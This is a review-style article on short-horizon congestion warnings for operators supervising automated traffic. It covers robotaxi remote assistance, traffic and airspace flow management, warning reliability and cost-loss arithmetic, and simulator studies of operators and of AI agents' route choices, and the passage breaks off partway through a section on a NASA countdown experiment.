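# Short-horizon congestion warnings for human operators of automated traffic: effects on oversight and on the operator's own understanding

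## What the operator does and what a forecast warning adds

A short-horizon congestion warning is an alert that a road, a junction or a block of airspace will probably become congested within a stated short time, usually minutes, before anyone can see the congestion. Its user is an operator, a person who monitors automated traffic and can intervene by rerouting, holding or advising vehicles, or by changing controls such as signals and signs. Operators usually have more ways to prevent a queue when they hear about it early.

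An operator who gets a dependable warning whenever a junction is about to fill has little reason to work out why it fills, and after a year in the job may be no better at foreseeing jams than on the first day. No experiment appears to have given congestion forecasts to people supervising a driverless fleet and then taken the forecasts away, so the evidence on whether this happens is indirect and comes mostly from related jobs. How far those findings apply to fleet supervisors depends on what people in the related jobs do day to day.

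### Remote assistance for driverless fleets

A driverless taxi or truck runs on an automated driving system, the sensors, computers and software that steer, brake and choose the path. The companies that run these vehicles also employ remote assistants, who work from an operations centre and help when the system encounters something ambiguous. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes this work at the leading American robotaxi company. For example, a car that encounters an odd arrangement of cones at a construction site may send a question about which lane they close. The assistant can look through the car's exterior cameras, rewind the footage and study a 3D picture of what the car has detected. The assistant then answers the question, names a lane to use or, in the most complex cases, proposes a path. The driving system stays in control throughout and can reject the advice.

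About 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). That works out at roughly 43 vehicles per assistant, and it is tempting to picture each assistant watching 43 cars. They do nothing of the kind. Waymo's assistants do not continuously monitor any vehicle or set of vehicles; they wait for the next request, whichever car it comes from. (The fleet has grown since. Stumpf, in *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*, put it at roughly 4,000 cars in October 2026, citing a report by Semafor.)

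Seven companies, including Aurora (2026) and Zoox, gave more detail about their remote assistants when Senator Edward Markey questioned them. Waymo replied that an exchange typically lasts seconds, that the assistant then returns to a general pool, and that the car resolves the vast majority of its requests before anyone answers. Tesla gives its operators more commands. They can move a car a short distance forwards or backwards, lock and unlock its doors, reboot its systems, and change its destination or a waypoint. As a last resort they can drive it directly, at no more than 10 mph. An assistant at Motional might suggest two lane changes in a row to take a car around a blocked pickup area instead of leaving it to wait. None of the seven disclosed how often assistants intervene, as Markey pointed out in Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles*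 (2026).

Almost all of this help is for one car at a time. Congestion is different because the right instruction for one car depends on where the others are. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed in pictures of the December 2025 San Francisco power cut that some stalled robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam could require freeing certain cars first, which Smith suspects is hard for a system that treats every car as independent.

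Some measures affect many cars at once. Zoox tracks its assistants' workload and will reduce the number of robotaxis in service when it gets too high. California adopted rules in April 2026 that let local emergency officials close an area to driverless vehicles; companies must then direct their fleets to leave it within two minutes, according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). Zoox acts on its staff's workload and the California officials act on an emergency already under way, so neither measure responds to a congestion forecast.

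A congestion warning would therefore do little for the assistant who answers a question about traffic cones, but it would matter to whoever can hold cars at a depot or reroute fifty of them. In a driverless fleet, that may be a different person or a piece of software.

### Road traffic management centres

A traffic management centre is a control room from which staff monitor and manage a road network. Most of the vehicles have human drivers, so the automation is in the roadside equipment. According to the Federal Highway Administration (FHWA), software in the centre often controls ramp meters, the signals that let cars onto a freeway a few at a time, while operators monitor and manage lane controls, message signs and the response to incidents. The *Primer for Handbook for Developing a TMC Operations Manual* adds traffic signals to the equipment under the centre's control.

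The operator pieces together a view of traffic from several sources. FHWA's Office of Operations lists closed-circuit cameras, loop detectors (wire coils in the road surface that register passing vehicles) and probes (vehicles that report their own movements) as sources of information on congestion. News of a crash may come from a camera or a phone call to the police. PIARC's *Highway Network Operations*, a reference work from the World Road Association, also lists sensors that measure queue length and a wall of screens for the camera images. In response, the operator can post travel times or congestion levels on message signs, change speed limits on some roads, or send out police, fire crews and service patrols.

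Unlike the remote assistant, this operator looks after a network, but has only limited control over it. Drivers can ignore the advice on a message sign, whereas a fleet company could in principle send a new route to every one of its cars. An experiment in a simulated traffic centre therefore resembles the supervision of a driverless fleet more in the scale of the problem than in how much control the operator has over traffic.

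### Air traffic flow management

Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart. A separate group, the traffic managers, try to prevent too many aircraft from arriving in the same sector, or block of airspace, at once. *Incremental, Probabilistic Decision Making for En Route Traffic Management*, by Wanke and Greenbaum, describes the traffic manager's job in the United States in about 2007, when forecast alerts were already part of it.

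The software predicted each aircraft's path from flight plans or schedules, wind forecasts and, for aircraft in the air, radar reports. It used these paths to calculate the peak number of aircraft in most sectors for every 15-minute period over the next several hours, and compared each peak with a threshold, the Monitor/Alert Parameter. A sector whose predicted peak exceeded the threshold turned yellow or red on the manager's map. Red meant that the aircraft already in the air were enough to exceed the threshold. Yellow meant that the excess depended on flights still on the ground, whose departure times are much harder to predict, so yellow alerts were generally less reliable than red ones.

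The manager could then delay flights on the ground, reroute them, or impose a minimum spacing, known as miles-in-trail, between aircraft on the same path. These measures usually applied to whole flows of traffic, such as every flight between two airports, and managers had no tool for testing them beforehand.

Of these jobs, traffic management is the closest in form to the operator's, because in both a person manages a network and receives alerts about congestion that has not yet happened. But traffic managers work from 30 minutes to several hours ahead and can often wait for the next forecast before committing to a response, while an operator with ten minutes' notice of a blocked junction often cannot.

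### Four kinds of aid

Forecast warnings appear on the operator's screen alongside other aids, and a finding about one aid may not hold for another. They are most often confused with detection alerts, which report a problem that has already begun, such as a stopped vehicle or a queue that has reached a sensor, and involve no prediction.

A continuous predictive display shows the expected state of the network in quiet periods as well as bad ones. The American airspace software offered this alongside its warnings, since managers could view the 15-minute predictions as a matrix as well as coloured sectors. A manager reading the matrix has to find the number that matters, whereas the software colours the relevant sectors automatically.

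A recommended action also includes a remedy. For example, Wanke and Greenbaum proposed software that would choose which flights to reroute or delay. A forecast warning only gives a prediction, such as "this junction will probably be full in ten minutes", and the operator decides whether to believe it, whether to act, and how.

### One junction and its vocabulary

Suppose a road closes at 8:00 and its traffic diverts to a nearby junction. By 8:15 the queue there has outgrown its road and blocked the next junction upstream, which traffic engineers call spillback. Lead time is the time between a warning and the event it forecasts, so a forecast warning at 8:05 gives ten minutes and a detection alert at 8:15 gives none. The operator can't use all ten minutes, because reading the warning and choosing a response takes a minute or two, and cars that have already passed the last turn-off before the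 queue will keep arriving whatever the operator does.

An experienced operator may not need the warning. The operator's own model, also called a mental model, is the knowledge of how the network behaves that the operator uses to predict traffic without help. An operator with a good model who hears about the closure at 8:00 expects trouble at the junction in about a quarter of an hour, sooner on a school day and perhaps not at all on a Sunday. That is five minutes more notice than the warning gives. The operator can also predict things the warning doesn't cover, such as where the queue will go if the operator diverts it.

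A warning system can make two kinds of error: false alarms, which are warnings with no event after them, and misses, which are events with no warning before them. As an invented example, suppose the road closes on 100 mornings, nobody intervenes, and the junction fills on 60 of them. The warning sounds on 70 mornings and the junction fills on 54 of those, so there are 16 false alarms. The junction also fills on 6 of the 30 mornings without a warning, so there are 6 misses. The positive predictive value, the share of warnings that are followed by the event if nobody acts, is 54 out of 70, or about 77%.

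The operator can respond to such a system with two separate habits, compliance and reliance. Compliance is acting when the warning sounds. An operator who always complies will divert traffic unnecessarily on 16 of the 70 mornings with a warning. Reliance is taking the absence of a warning to mean that nothing needs attention. An operator who always relies on this system will face unexpected congestion on 6 of the 30 mornings without a warning. An operator can have one habit without the other, and many would act on every warning but still check the junction when there is none.

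A forecast of what will happen "if nobody acts" is hard to check in a real control room, because somebody usually does act. If the operator diverts traffic at 8:05 and the junction stays clear, the log shows a warning with no congestion after it, just as it would after a false alarm. A raw count from the log therefore makes a useful warning look worse than it is. Forecasts can also err mostly in one direction. In the American airspace system, the longer-range forecast counts were too low more often than too high because they left out flights that had not yet filed a plan. Errors of this kind lead to congestion without a warning.

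### Three outcomes that need separate tests

Whether a warning helped can be judged on at least three things: how well the operator performs with it (assisted performance), how well the same operator performs without it (unassisted performance), and how well the operator knows the network. Researchers can test this knowledge by freezing a simulation at the moment a road closes and asking the operator which junction will fill, and when. Studies often conflate the three, usually by measuring only assisted performance and drawing conclusions about all of them.

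In a hypothetical example with invented numbers, two groups of new operators train in a simulator. At the start, without warnings, each group prevents spillback in 8 of 20 closures and gets 9 of 20 predictions right. Both groups then practise for a week, one with forecast warnings and the other without. The table shows two possible sets of final test results for the warning group.

| Group | Spillback prevented, practice conditions (of 20) | Spillback prevented, no warnings (of 20) | Correct predictions (of 20) |
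|---|---|---|---|
| Practised without warnings | 12 | 12 | 14 |
| Practised with warnings, learned as much | 17 | 12 | 14 |
| Practised with warnings, learned nothing | 17 | 8 | 9 |

The first column of results shows 17 clear junctions against 12 either way. A researcher who stops there can correctly report a success, since more junctions stayed clear, but only the other two columns show whether the operators learned anything about the network while they had the warnings to predict congestion for them.

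The operators in the bottom row are still at the 8 and 9 they began with, but they missed what the other group learned from a week of unaided practice. Veterans who already knew the junction well could fall below their own starting point, which would be a loss of skill and arguably more serious. Without a test before the practice begins, nobody can distinguish a failure to learn from a loss of skill.

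An operator's unassisted performance can also differ from their knowledge. An operator who diverts traffic out of habit every time a particular road closes might do well with the warnings off, yet not know what would happen if a different road closed. Asking for predictions about closures that nobody has practised would reveal this gap. Another operator might predict every queue correctly but act too slowly to stop any of them, which a timed trial without warnings would show.

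The measures in everyday use mostly assess actions. *Transportation Management Center (TMC) Operator Performance* suggests checking whether the operator activated the correct sign, posted the correct message and did so within a specified time. These are sensible checks for a manager to make, but an operator described in either of the lower two rows could score well on all of them as long as the warnings kept coming.

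## Calculations and simulations: when a forecast can change the outcome

A congestion warning can help an operator prevent a queue only if it is correct and arrives early enough to act on. An operator who acts on a wrong warning diverts traffic for nothing. Simple arithmetic shows how much notice an operator needs and how often warnings must be right to be worth acting on.

### How much notice is enough

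Suppose 30 vehicles a minute arrive at a junction that can easily handle them. A lorry then stalls and cuts the junction's capacity to 24 vehicles a minute, so a queue grows by 6 vehicles a minute. The road behind the junction has room for 60 vehicles, so spillback begins 10 minutes after the lorry stalls.

An operator without a warning notices the queue on a camera at minute 5 and takes 2 minutes to choose a diversion. The diversion reduces arrivals 4 minutes later, at minute 11, but the queue blocks the next junction at minute 10.

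With a warning at minute 0, the same diversion takes effect at minute 6, when the queue has 36 vehicles. If it removes 6 vehicles a minute, the queue stays at 36. If it removes 10, the queue shrinks by 4 a minute and is gone by minute 15.

The latest useful warning comes at minute 4, since 4 + 2 + 4 = 10. The general condition is:

lead time ≥ time to decide + time for the action to take effect

Here that means at least 6 minutes. A sensible operator would want more, because at minute 10 the road is full and a small burst of traffic would block the next junction.

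The warning at minute 0 gives the operator 5 more minutes, but with these timings it changes the outcome only if the road takes between about 6 and 11 minutes to fill. If the queue grew by 12 vehicles a minute, the road would fill in 5 minutes and even the warning would come too late. If it grew by 3 a minute, the road would take 20 minutes to fill, and an operator who noticed the queue at minute 5, without the warning, would still have enough time to act.

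*Distributed Fiber-Optic Sensing based Single-Lane Abnormal Event Detection in Low-Density Traffic Flow* (2025) simulates a two-lane stretch of expressway with one lane blocked. Congestion began after around 9 minutes when 3 or 4 vehicles arrived a minute, and after less than a minute when 23 or 24 did. An operator trying to prevent spillback would have somewhat longer, because spillback comes after congestion begins. Even so, a useful warning on the busier road might have to come before the lane was blocked. That is possible when the cause is a stadium emptying at a known time, but hardly possible when it is a stalled lorry.

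Earlier warnings are also less reliable. Jones, in *Approaches to Enhance Driver Situational Assessment Aids*, describes this trade-off for collision warnings in cars. An earlier alert gives the driver more time to respond but is more likely to be unnecessary, because the sensor was wrong or the hazard has gone away by itself. *BATON* (2026) measures a similar trade-off in forecasts of when a driver and an automated driving system will hand over control. In one test, a model with one false alarm per hour of driving caught 28% of the handovers, but only 12% of them at least 3 seconds ahead. The trade-off probably applies to traffic control too, but these percentages don't, because congestion builds over minutes.

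### Why most warnings can be false

Suppose a system divides the day into short periods and predicts whether a junction will be congested in each one. Congestion occurs in 5% of periods. The system issues warnings for 90% of the congested periods (its hit rate) and 10% of the clear ones (its false-alarm rate).

Of 1,000 periods, 50 have congestion, and the system warns of 45 of them. It also gives false warnings in 95 of the 950 clear periods. So 45 of its 140 warnings are correct, a positive predictive value of 32%. An operator who knew only the hit rate and the false-alarm rate would probably expect a much higher value.

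The result depends heavily on the base rate, or how often congestion occurs. The road-closure system described earlier also caught 90% of jams, but it gave false warnings on 40% of clear mornings, four times as often as the newer system. Yet 77% of its warnings were right, because the junction filled on 60 mornings out of 100. The table shows how the newer system's result changes with the base rate.

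| Periods with congestion | True warnings per 1,000 periods | False warnings per 1,000 periods | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18 | 98 | 16% |
| 5% | 45 | 95 | 32% |
| 20% | 180 | 80 | 69% |

Parasuraman, Hancock and Olofinboba (1997) made the same argument about cars in *Alarm Effectiveness in Driver-centered Collision-Warning Systems*. Collisions are so rare that even a sensitive detector with a low false-alarm rate will produce mostly false alarms.

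Better prediction helps, but even an accurate forecast gives many false warnings when congestion is rare. *HERMES* (2026) presents a model that predicts traffic conflicts (near-collisions between road users) at junctions with signals. The model caught about 96% of conflicts at a false-alarm rate of 5%. If a congestion forecast performed as well, and congestion occurred in 5% of periods, about half of its warnings would be correct. If congestion occurred in 2% of periods, only 28% of warnings would be correct.

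People use "false-alarm rate" for two different measures. Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, divides false alarms by the number of occasions without the event, which gives 10% in the example. Roulston and Smith (2004), in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*, divide them by the number of warnings, which gives 68% for the same system. *Real-World Deployment and Assessment of a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning-Based Variable Speed Limit* (2025) uses the second measure to evaluate a speed-limit system. A control room buying a system with "10% false alarms" should ask which measure the seller used.

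The absence of a warning is far more reliable than a warning. Of the 860 periods without a warning, only 5 become congested, or about 0.6%. An operator could reasonably stop checking the junction when there is no warning, while doubting every warning the system gives.

Real figures for congestion are hard to find. According to *Adaptive Graph Pruning with Sudden-Events Evaluation for Traffic Prediction* (2025), most traffic-prediction studies report average errors. A model that is accurate through hours of steady traffic can have a small average error and still miss the few minutes when traffic breaks down. The average error also does not show how many of the model's warnings would be false.

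### When a warning is worth acting on

A warning that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if acting does much less harm than the congestion would. Meteorologists have a simple rule for deciding when to act on such a warning, which Richardson derives for users of weather forecasts.

Let C be the cost of acting, such as the extra travel time of diverted vehicles. Let L be the loss that the action would avoid if congestion was on its way, and p the probability that it is. An operator who acts pays C whatever happens. An operator who does nothing pays L if congestion comes and nothing otherwise, which averages out at pL. Acting is cheaper when C is less than pL, so the operator should act when

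p > C / L

Suppose a diversion adds 20 vehicle-hours of travel and avoids 100 vehicle-hours of delay if the junction would otherwise have jammed. Diverting is then worthwhile on average when the chance of congestion is above 20%. With congestion in 5% of periods, a warning means a 32% chance of congestion, so the operator should divert. Over 1,000 periods, the 140 diversions add 2,800 vehicle-hours of travel and avoid 4,500 of delay, a net saving of 1,700.

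If congestion occurs in only 2% of periods, the chance of congestion after a warning is about 16%, and the operator should leave traffic alone. Acting on all 116 warnings would add 2,320 vehicle-hours and save 1,800, a net increase of 520. The hit rate, the false-alarm rate and the vehicle-hours added by each diversion are the same in both cases. An operator could therefore be right to act on a system's warnings in the morning peak and ignore them at midday.

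The rule depends on several assumptions, some of them doubtful in a control room. The forecast probabilities must match experience, so that congestion follows about 30% of the time when the forecast is 30%. The rule also assumes that a diversion does the same harm whether or not the junction would have jammed. It puts every consequence on one scale, although an ambulance stuck in a queue is hard to express in vehicle-hours. Finally, it is based only on the average result over many decisions, so an operator who particularly wants to avoid a rare disaster might reasonably act at a lower probability.

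L is the loss the action would avoid, which may be much less than the total loss from the jam. If the warning comes so late that a diversion saves only 40 of the 100 vehicle-hours, the threshold rises from 20% to 50%, and a warning with a 32% chance of being right is no longer worth acting on. A later warning therefore has to be more reliable to be useful.

Richardson lists cost–loss ratios from other fields, including 0.125 for gritting roads in winter and 0.01 to 0.12 for deciding how much fuel an aircraft should carry. If diverting traffic had the same ratio as gritting, the threshold would be 12.5%, and the operator should act on the warnings even at the 2% base rate.

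A forecast's value depends on who uses it. Richardson found that five-day rain forecasts gave users with a cost-loss ratio near 0.3 up to 40% of the benefit of a perfect forecast, but gave users below 0.2 or above 0.6 no benefit. Someone whose protection costs very little compared with the possible loss may do best to protect every time, whatever the forecast. This is a reason to give operators a probability instead of a plain warning, which relies on a threshold someone else chose.

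Following the rule can also produce many false alarms. Roulston and Smith apply it to Aesop's shepherd boy, and estimate that the cost of turning out the villagers is about a tenth of the value of the sheep a wolf would eat. The boy should then shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, even though up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false. They also calculate that if people obey less as false alarms accumulate, the best threshold for a warning can be well above C/L.

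### Acting now or waiting for a better forecast

The cost–loss rule assumes that an operator must act on the current forecast or not at all, but an operator with enough lead time can wait for the next one. Wanke and Greenbaum simulated this choice for air traffic in *Sequential Congestion Management with Weather Forecast Uncertainty*. They took four sectors near Washington, D.C., reduced their capacity as a storm would, and generated 1,000 possible ways the traffic and weather could develop.

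Software could delay or reroute flights at three decision points, the first of them 75 minutes before the congestion. At the first two, it could do nothing, act partially, or act on all the congestion it expected. At the last, it tried to resolve whatever remained. Wanke and Greenbaum compared the 16 resulting strategies on delay, cost to the airlines, and how many sectors still had a better-than-even chance of congestion in any 15-minute interval.

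Acting fully at the start was the most expensive approach. Even with a perfect weather forecast, it caused about 580 to 600 minutes of delay and cost about $17,000 to $18,000, partly because it moved flights that would have caused no trouble. Waiting until the last decision point caused only 147 minutes of delay and cost about $7,000, but by then too few flights were left to move, and some congestion remained.

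One of the best strategies was to act a little at the start and more firmly at the second decision point. It caused 225 minutes of delay, cost about $8,800 and resolved all the congestion the software predicted.

In the simulation, a less certain weather forecast favoured acting earlier, although one might expect it to favour waiting. With the least certain weather, starting with partial action still worked, but its average cost rose by 29%. Strategies that did nothing at the first decision point left more congestion than before, because the storm sometimes turned out worse than expected when few options remained.

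These results come from one scenario, in which software chose the flights and no traffic manager was involved. The scenario also allows more time than the road operator has. With 10 minutes until spillback and a 6-minute response, the operator can wait 4 minutes at most, perhaps long enough for one more forecast. The operator could still divert a few vehicles at minute 0, which would slow the queue's growth and give more time to decide whether to divert others.

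### A perfect forecast that didn't shorten the queues

So far the operator has always had a useful action available, but this may not always be true. Long, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *When Better Traffic Forecasts Fail to Improve Signal Control*, tested whether forecasts improved traffic signal control at nine junctions in the Chinese city of Xuancheng. They simulated traffic reconstructed from real records of 29 days in April 2023, with a computer program controlling the signals, and kept seven of the days for the final test.

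They first built forecasts of how many vehicles would enter the network in each of the next 15 minutes. On the test days, the average error was about 4% smaller than that of a simple historical average. Each forecast included a range designed to contain the true number 90% of the time. The ranges did so 90.7% of the time overall, but only 75.7% of the time when demand was unusually high, which is when an operator would most want to rely on them.

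Long and colleagues then used the forecasts in a program that controlled traffic signals. Every 30 seconds, the program tried different signal settings in a simplified model of the next minute and chose the settings with the lowest score. The score counted vehicles in queues and added a penalty for roads more than 80% full. They compared three versions of the program. One assumed that no more vehicles would arrive during the minute, another used the forecasts, and a third was given the actual departure times of future vehicles to within five seconds.

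They also ran the signals on fixed timings and with MaxPressure, a well-known method that gives green to traffic with a long queue behind it and space ahead of it. Neither uses a forecast. The table shows averages for 7:00 to 8:00 on the seven test days.

| Control method | Queueing (vehicle-seconds) | Road-time at 80% full or more |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed timings | 1,069,814 | 13.63% |
| MaxPressure | 851,685 | 9.59% |
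| Look-ahead, no future arrivals | 851,022 | 10.37% |
| Look-ahead, forecast arrivals | 902,821 | 10.33% |
| Look-ahead, perfect information | 879,866 | 9.97% |

Queues were 6.1% longer with the forecasts than without them, and 3.4% longer with perfect information. With only seven test days, neither difference is reliable. The 95% interval ran from 12.9% longer to 1.2% shorter for the forecasts, and from 7.2% longer to 3.1% shorter for perfect information. With perfect information, roads spent 3.8% less time nearly full, but that result was also uncertain. Long and colleagues report no stable benefit for queues, but they did not show that forecasts do harm.

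To check whether the program could use a forecast at all, Long and colleagues invented a junction where two streams of traffic had similar queues and a burst of vehicles was about to join one of them. The program gave green to the wrong stream when it had no information about the burst, and to the right one when it did. The forecast reduced the cost the program calculated from 3,195.8 to 1,230.0, or by 61.5%.

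Seven of the nine real junctions had only one distinct signal setting in the simulation, so no forecast could change what the program did there. The other two had eight settings each. Anyone who judged by the total of nine controlled junctions would have greatly overestimated what a forecast could achieve.

Long and colleagues suggest other reasons. In the program's model of the next minute, competing streams shared green time in proportion to their queues, while in the simulation traffic went first come, first served. More information may have led the program to act more boldly on this slightly wrong model, though they didn't test this separately. The program was also meant both to shorten queues and to keep roads from filling, and perfect information may have helped with one at the expense of the other.

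Earlier versions of the experiment had two faults that could easily occur in a warning tool. They forecast the total traffic on each road but not which way it would turn, although the signals had to choose between turning movements. They also used the complete count for a minute before the minute was over, which no real system could do. Correcting both faults did not produce a reliable improvement.

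The control program looked only one minute ahead and could only change signals, so its situation differs from that of an operator who has ten minutes and can divert traffic. The study is also a preprint and covers one city in one month. But its test with perfect information would work just as well with human operators. If operators in a simulator do no better with a perfect forecast than with none, a more accurate forecast is unlikely to help them, and the developers should examine what operators can do with it. In Xuancheng, MaxPressure cut queueing by 20% compared with fixed timings, using only data on existing queues.

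### Sending one warning to many drivers

A control room that expects congestion could warn every driver or vehicle and let each choose a route. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) shows, using a commuting game, that this can go badly wrong.

The game has two identical roads. A trip on either road takes 20 minutes, plus 80 minutes multiplied by the share of commuters using that road. Each trip therefore takes 60 minutes if commuters split evenly between the roads, and 100 minutes if they all take the same one.

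In the main experiment, the commuters were 50 AI agents, each a separate call to the same GPT language model. They chose a road in every round and could see their own road and travel time for the previous five. Ezaki and colleagues ran the game under four conditions, ten times each, for 60 rounds:

| Message to every agent | Typical travel time (minutes) |
|---|---|
| None | 96 |
| Yesterday's travel times on both roads | 71 |
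| A tip naming the road that was less crowded yesterday | 64 |
| The same tip, plus a warning that many drivers may follow it and crowd that road | 95 |

Without a message, nearly all the agents changed roads every day, so the crowd moved back and forth. The tip alone kept traffic nearly balanced between the roads. When Ezaki and colleagues added the warning, about 96% of the agents ended up on one road and stayed there. Most seem to have reasoned that everyone else would follow the tip, so they avoided the recommended road. The same warning appeared the next day, with the same result.

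With 47 agents on one road and 3 on the other, the trip on the crowded road took 95 minutes. Any one agent there could have cut its trip to 26 minutes by switching, but hardly any did, and the pattern persisted after 100 rounds. The warning was much worse than the tip alone and about as bad as no message.

The size of the effect depended on the model. The warning added only about 3 minutes to the average trip with Claude Haiku 4.5 and about 5 with Gemini 3.5 Flash. When the original model could reason before answering, the average trip under the warning fell from about 92 minutes to between 70 and 75. But agents running a newer model, GPT-6 Luna, at its default reasoning setting crowded onto one road even when they received only the tip. The instruction to consider how others might react, which every agent received, may also have encouraged second-guessing.

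People did much better. Ezaki and colleagues recruited 240 participants in twelve groups of 20, and gave six groups the travel times and the other six the tip with the warning. Average travel time was about 62 minutes in both cases. Some participants usually followed the tip and others usually avoided it, which probably helped keep the roads balanced. By contrast, 98 of 100 agents playing a matching version with the warning followed the tip less than a tenth of the time.

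In another 24 groups, people and agents shared the roads, and everyone received the tip and the warning. With 5 agents among the 20 players, the average trip took about 61 minutes for people and agents alike. With 15 agents, it took 44 minutes for the people and 80 for the agents, because the agents crowded onto one road and the people learned to take the other. The people had a poor idea of why that road was empty. Their average guess at the share of agents was between 63% and 69%, whether the real share was 25%, 50% or 75%.

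### Why one operator is in a better position

A self-defeating forecast fails to come true because people respond to it. The agents warned that drivers would crowd onto the recommended road, and this warning was self-defeating because it led drivers to avoid that road.

Warnings about traffic jams can fail because of how drivers respond to them. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* (2010) describes how drivers who all receive the same news of a jam tend to overreact, and too many take the alternative road. Delays in the information make this worse. *Obscuring digital route choice information prevents delay-induced congestion* (2021) uses a mathematical model of route choice to show that out-of-date travel times can make traffic swing back and forth between roads, because by the time drivers reach the faster road, others have filled it. In the model, giving the information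 to only some drivers can prevent this congestion.

Ezaki and colleagues found something similar with groups of 20 agents. When all of them received yesterday's travel times, the average trip took 71 minutes. The average fell to 65 minutes when 5 of the agents received the tip and warning instead, but rose to 95 when all 20 did. A few agents who avoided the recommended road offset the tendency of the rest to choose it.

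An operator who controls the vehicles can choose how many to divert. At the junction with the stalled lorry, 30 vehicles arrive a minute and 24 can get through. Suppose the alternative road has room for 12 more vehicles a minute. The operator can divert 10 of the 30, and both roads keep moving. If every driver receives the warning instead and 25 of the 30 divert, the alternative road gets 13 more vehicles a minute than it can take, while the original junction gets only 5.

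By diverting traffic, the operator also prevents the predicted congestion, but here that is the purpose. However, the operator also needs a prediction for the alternative road, which an ordinary congestion warning doesn't provide.

Much of this advantage depends on control over individual vehicles, which a message sign doesn't give. With human drivers, personal recommendations can help. *From Social Simulation to Integrative System Design* refers to laboratory experiments in which such recommendations produced an almost ideal division of traffic, provided the system accounted for the people who would ignore them.

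The same problem arises when several operators receive the same warning and act separately. Three robotaxi companies and a traffic management centre might each divert 5 vehicles a minute onto a road with room for 12 more a minute. Each operator's plan would work if the others did nothing, but together they would send 20. If the companies used software built on the same language model, their decisions might be even more alike, though a game with two identical roads is weak evidence about what real fleets would do.

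## Experiments with warnings available: effects on operators' performance

A correct and timely warning may not improve an operator's performance, because the operator may be busy when it appears, misread it, or choose a poor response. Calculations don't account for these problems, so researchers have to test warnings on people.

No published experiment appears to have given congestion forecasts to people supervising a network of automated vehicles, with or without a later phase that takes the forecasts away. In *Smart Connected and Automated Vehicle Fleet Management*, Cummings, Rouphail and colleagues (2023) reported knowing of no published research, apart from their own earlier work, on how technology could support the thinking of dispatchers, the control-room staff who oversee a region's roads. They found that most studies of dispatching driverless vehicles were about algorithms that allocate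 vehicles better than people do.

### The nearest thing to a direct test

Cummings and colleagues built Congestion Alerting Decision Support (CADS), a tool for dispatchers in North Carolina. The user closes lanes on a map of the Raleigh area and sets the traffic volume, the share of automated vehicles and the share of drivers who follow rerouting advice. CADS then simulates the traffic and shows the expected delays on three alternative routes. It also highlights heavy congestion within about a kilometre of a school, hospital or fire station.

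In one example, a crash closed three lanes of a highway for half an hour. Adding automated cars, which always followed rerouting advice, reduced delays overall, but the cars that stayed on the highway benefited most, with delays about a minute shorter than those of the cars that rerouted. An operator who looked only at the diverted cars could easily conclude that the diversion had failed.

The example also assumed that a message sign would take 10 minutes to display a warning after the crash. With that delay, an operator with 10 minutes' notice of spillback would have no time left to divert traffic by sign.

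Dispatchers from the North Carolina Turnpike Authority tried CADS in sessions where a moderator showed them the tool and collected their comments as they used it. They found it easy to use and helpful for planning, but they couldn't say when they would use it, even in training. CADS runs on preset data instead of live traffic and is meant for planning hours to months ahead, while most of a dispatcher's work happens within minutes. The sessions did not measure whether anyone made better decisions with the tool.

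### How many driverless cars one person can watch

In *Overloaded, underloaded or in control*, Bogg and Birrell (2025) of Coventry University measured performance in a simulated control room for driverless cars. They asked 24 people to watch fleets of three, five, seven and nine cars for 15 minutes each. Each car appeared as a video of a drive around a simulated Coventry.

The cars often stopped, typically for about 20 seconds, at traffic lights, in queues or to let passengers in and out. Participants had to decide which stopped cars were stuck and assign those to another, imaginary operator. They did not drive or advise the cars. Each car made a longer stop about once every ten minutes, which was meant to tempt the participant into calling for help. The car might request assistance or stay put after the lights turned green. With nine cars, this happened nearly once a minute.

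People monitored best with five to seven cars and were most aware of the situation with five. They could manage nine for a while without a significant loss of performance. With only three, they tended to micromanage, and called for help when a car didn't need it.

These numbers apply to people who watch every car all the time, which Waymo's assistants don't do. No one in Coventry had to think about the network as a whole either, because each car's problem was separate from the others'.

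### An alert that made people intervene less

The Coventry simulator also had an alert, and *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026) examined what happened without it. A coloured border around each video showed the car's assessment of its situation. Green meant the car was moving, amber that it had stopped but would probably move again soon, and red that it might be permanently stuck. The border turned amber when a car had been stationary for 10 seconds. Participants could also see a stopwatch and a short text message giving the reason for the stop.

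The amber border is a detection alert, because it appears after the car has stopped. In the last event of each trial, Bogg and Birrell left it out for one car. They expected participants to miss more of the cars that needed help.

Instead, participants called for help more often without the alert, both at stops meant to prompt a call (p = 0.004) and at stops meant to be left alone (p = 0.002). The alert therefore seems to have prevented some useful calls as well as some unnecessary ones.

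Bogg and Birrell suggest that people feel a strong urge to do something about a stopped car, and that the amber border reassured them that the car had detected the situation. The colour code alone may explain the result. Participants had learned that amber meant a temporary stop and green meant a moving car, so a green border around a stationary car gave them good reason to suspect a fault.

The experiment has another weakness. Each participant saw only four events without the alert, always at the end of a trial, when they may have been more tired or impatient.

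Other information influenced participants more clearly. They helped 92% of the time when a car's message requested help and left the car alone 94% of the time when it didn't. The chance of a call also rose with the length of the stop, with a correlation of 0.83. More than half of the unnecessary calls were for cars letting passengers in or out, which took 45 seconds on average and gave the participant no sign of progress. Another 17% were for cars waiting in congestion.

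Bogg and Birrell recommend a confirming message when a car is behaving as expected and no message when the car is unsure. This reverses the usual practice, where silence means that all is well. It might work for stopped cars, because the operator can see the car and the stopwatch and notice that a message is missing. It would work much less well for congestion forecasts, because the road may look normal ten minutes before a jam and nothing would show the operator that a warning was due.

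### A countdown to an alarm

A NASA experiment on aircraft system failures showed the clearest benefit of a forecast. *Predictive Information*, by Trujillo, Bruneau and Press, tested a countdown to when a temperature, pressure or other reading would reach its alarm range. A countdown of "1:20" meant that the alarm would come in 1 minute and 20 seconds if nobody changed anything. An operator of automated traffic would receive a very similar warning, with "the junction will be full" in place of "the temperature will be too high".

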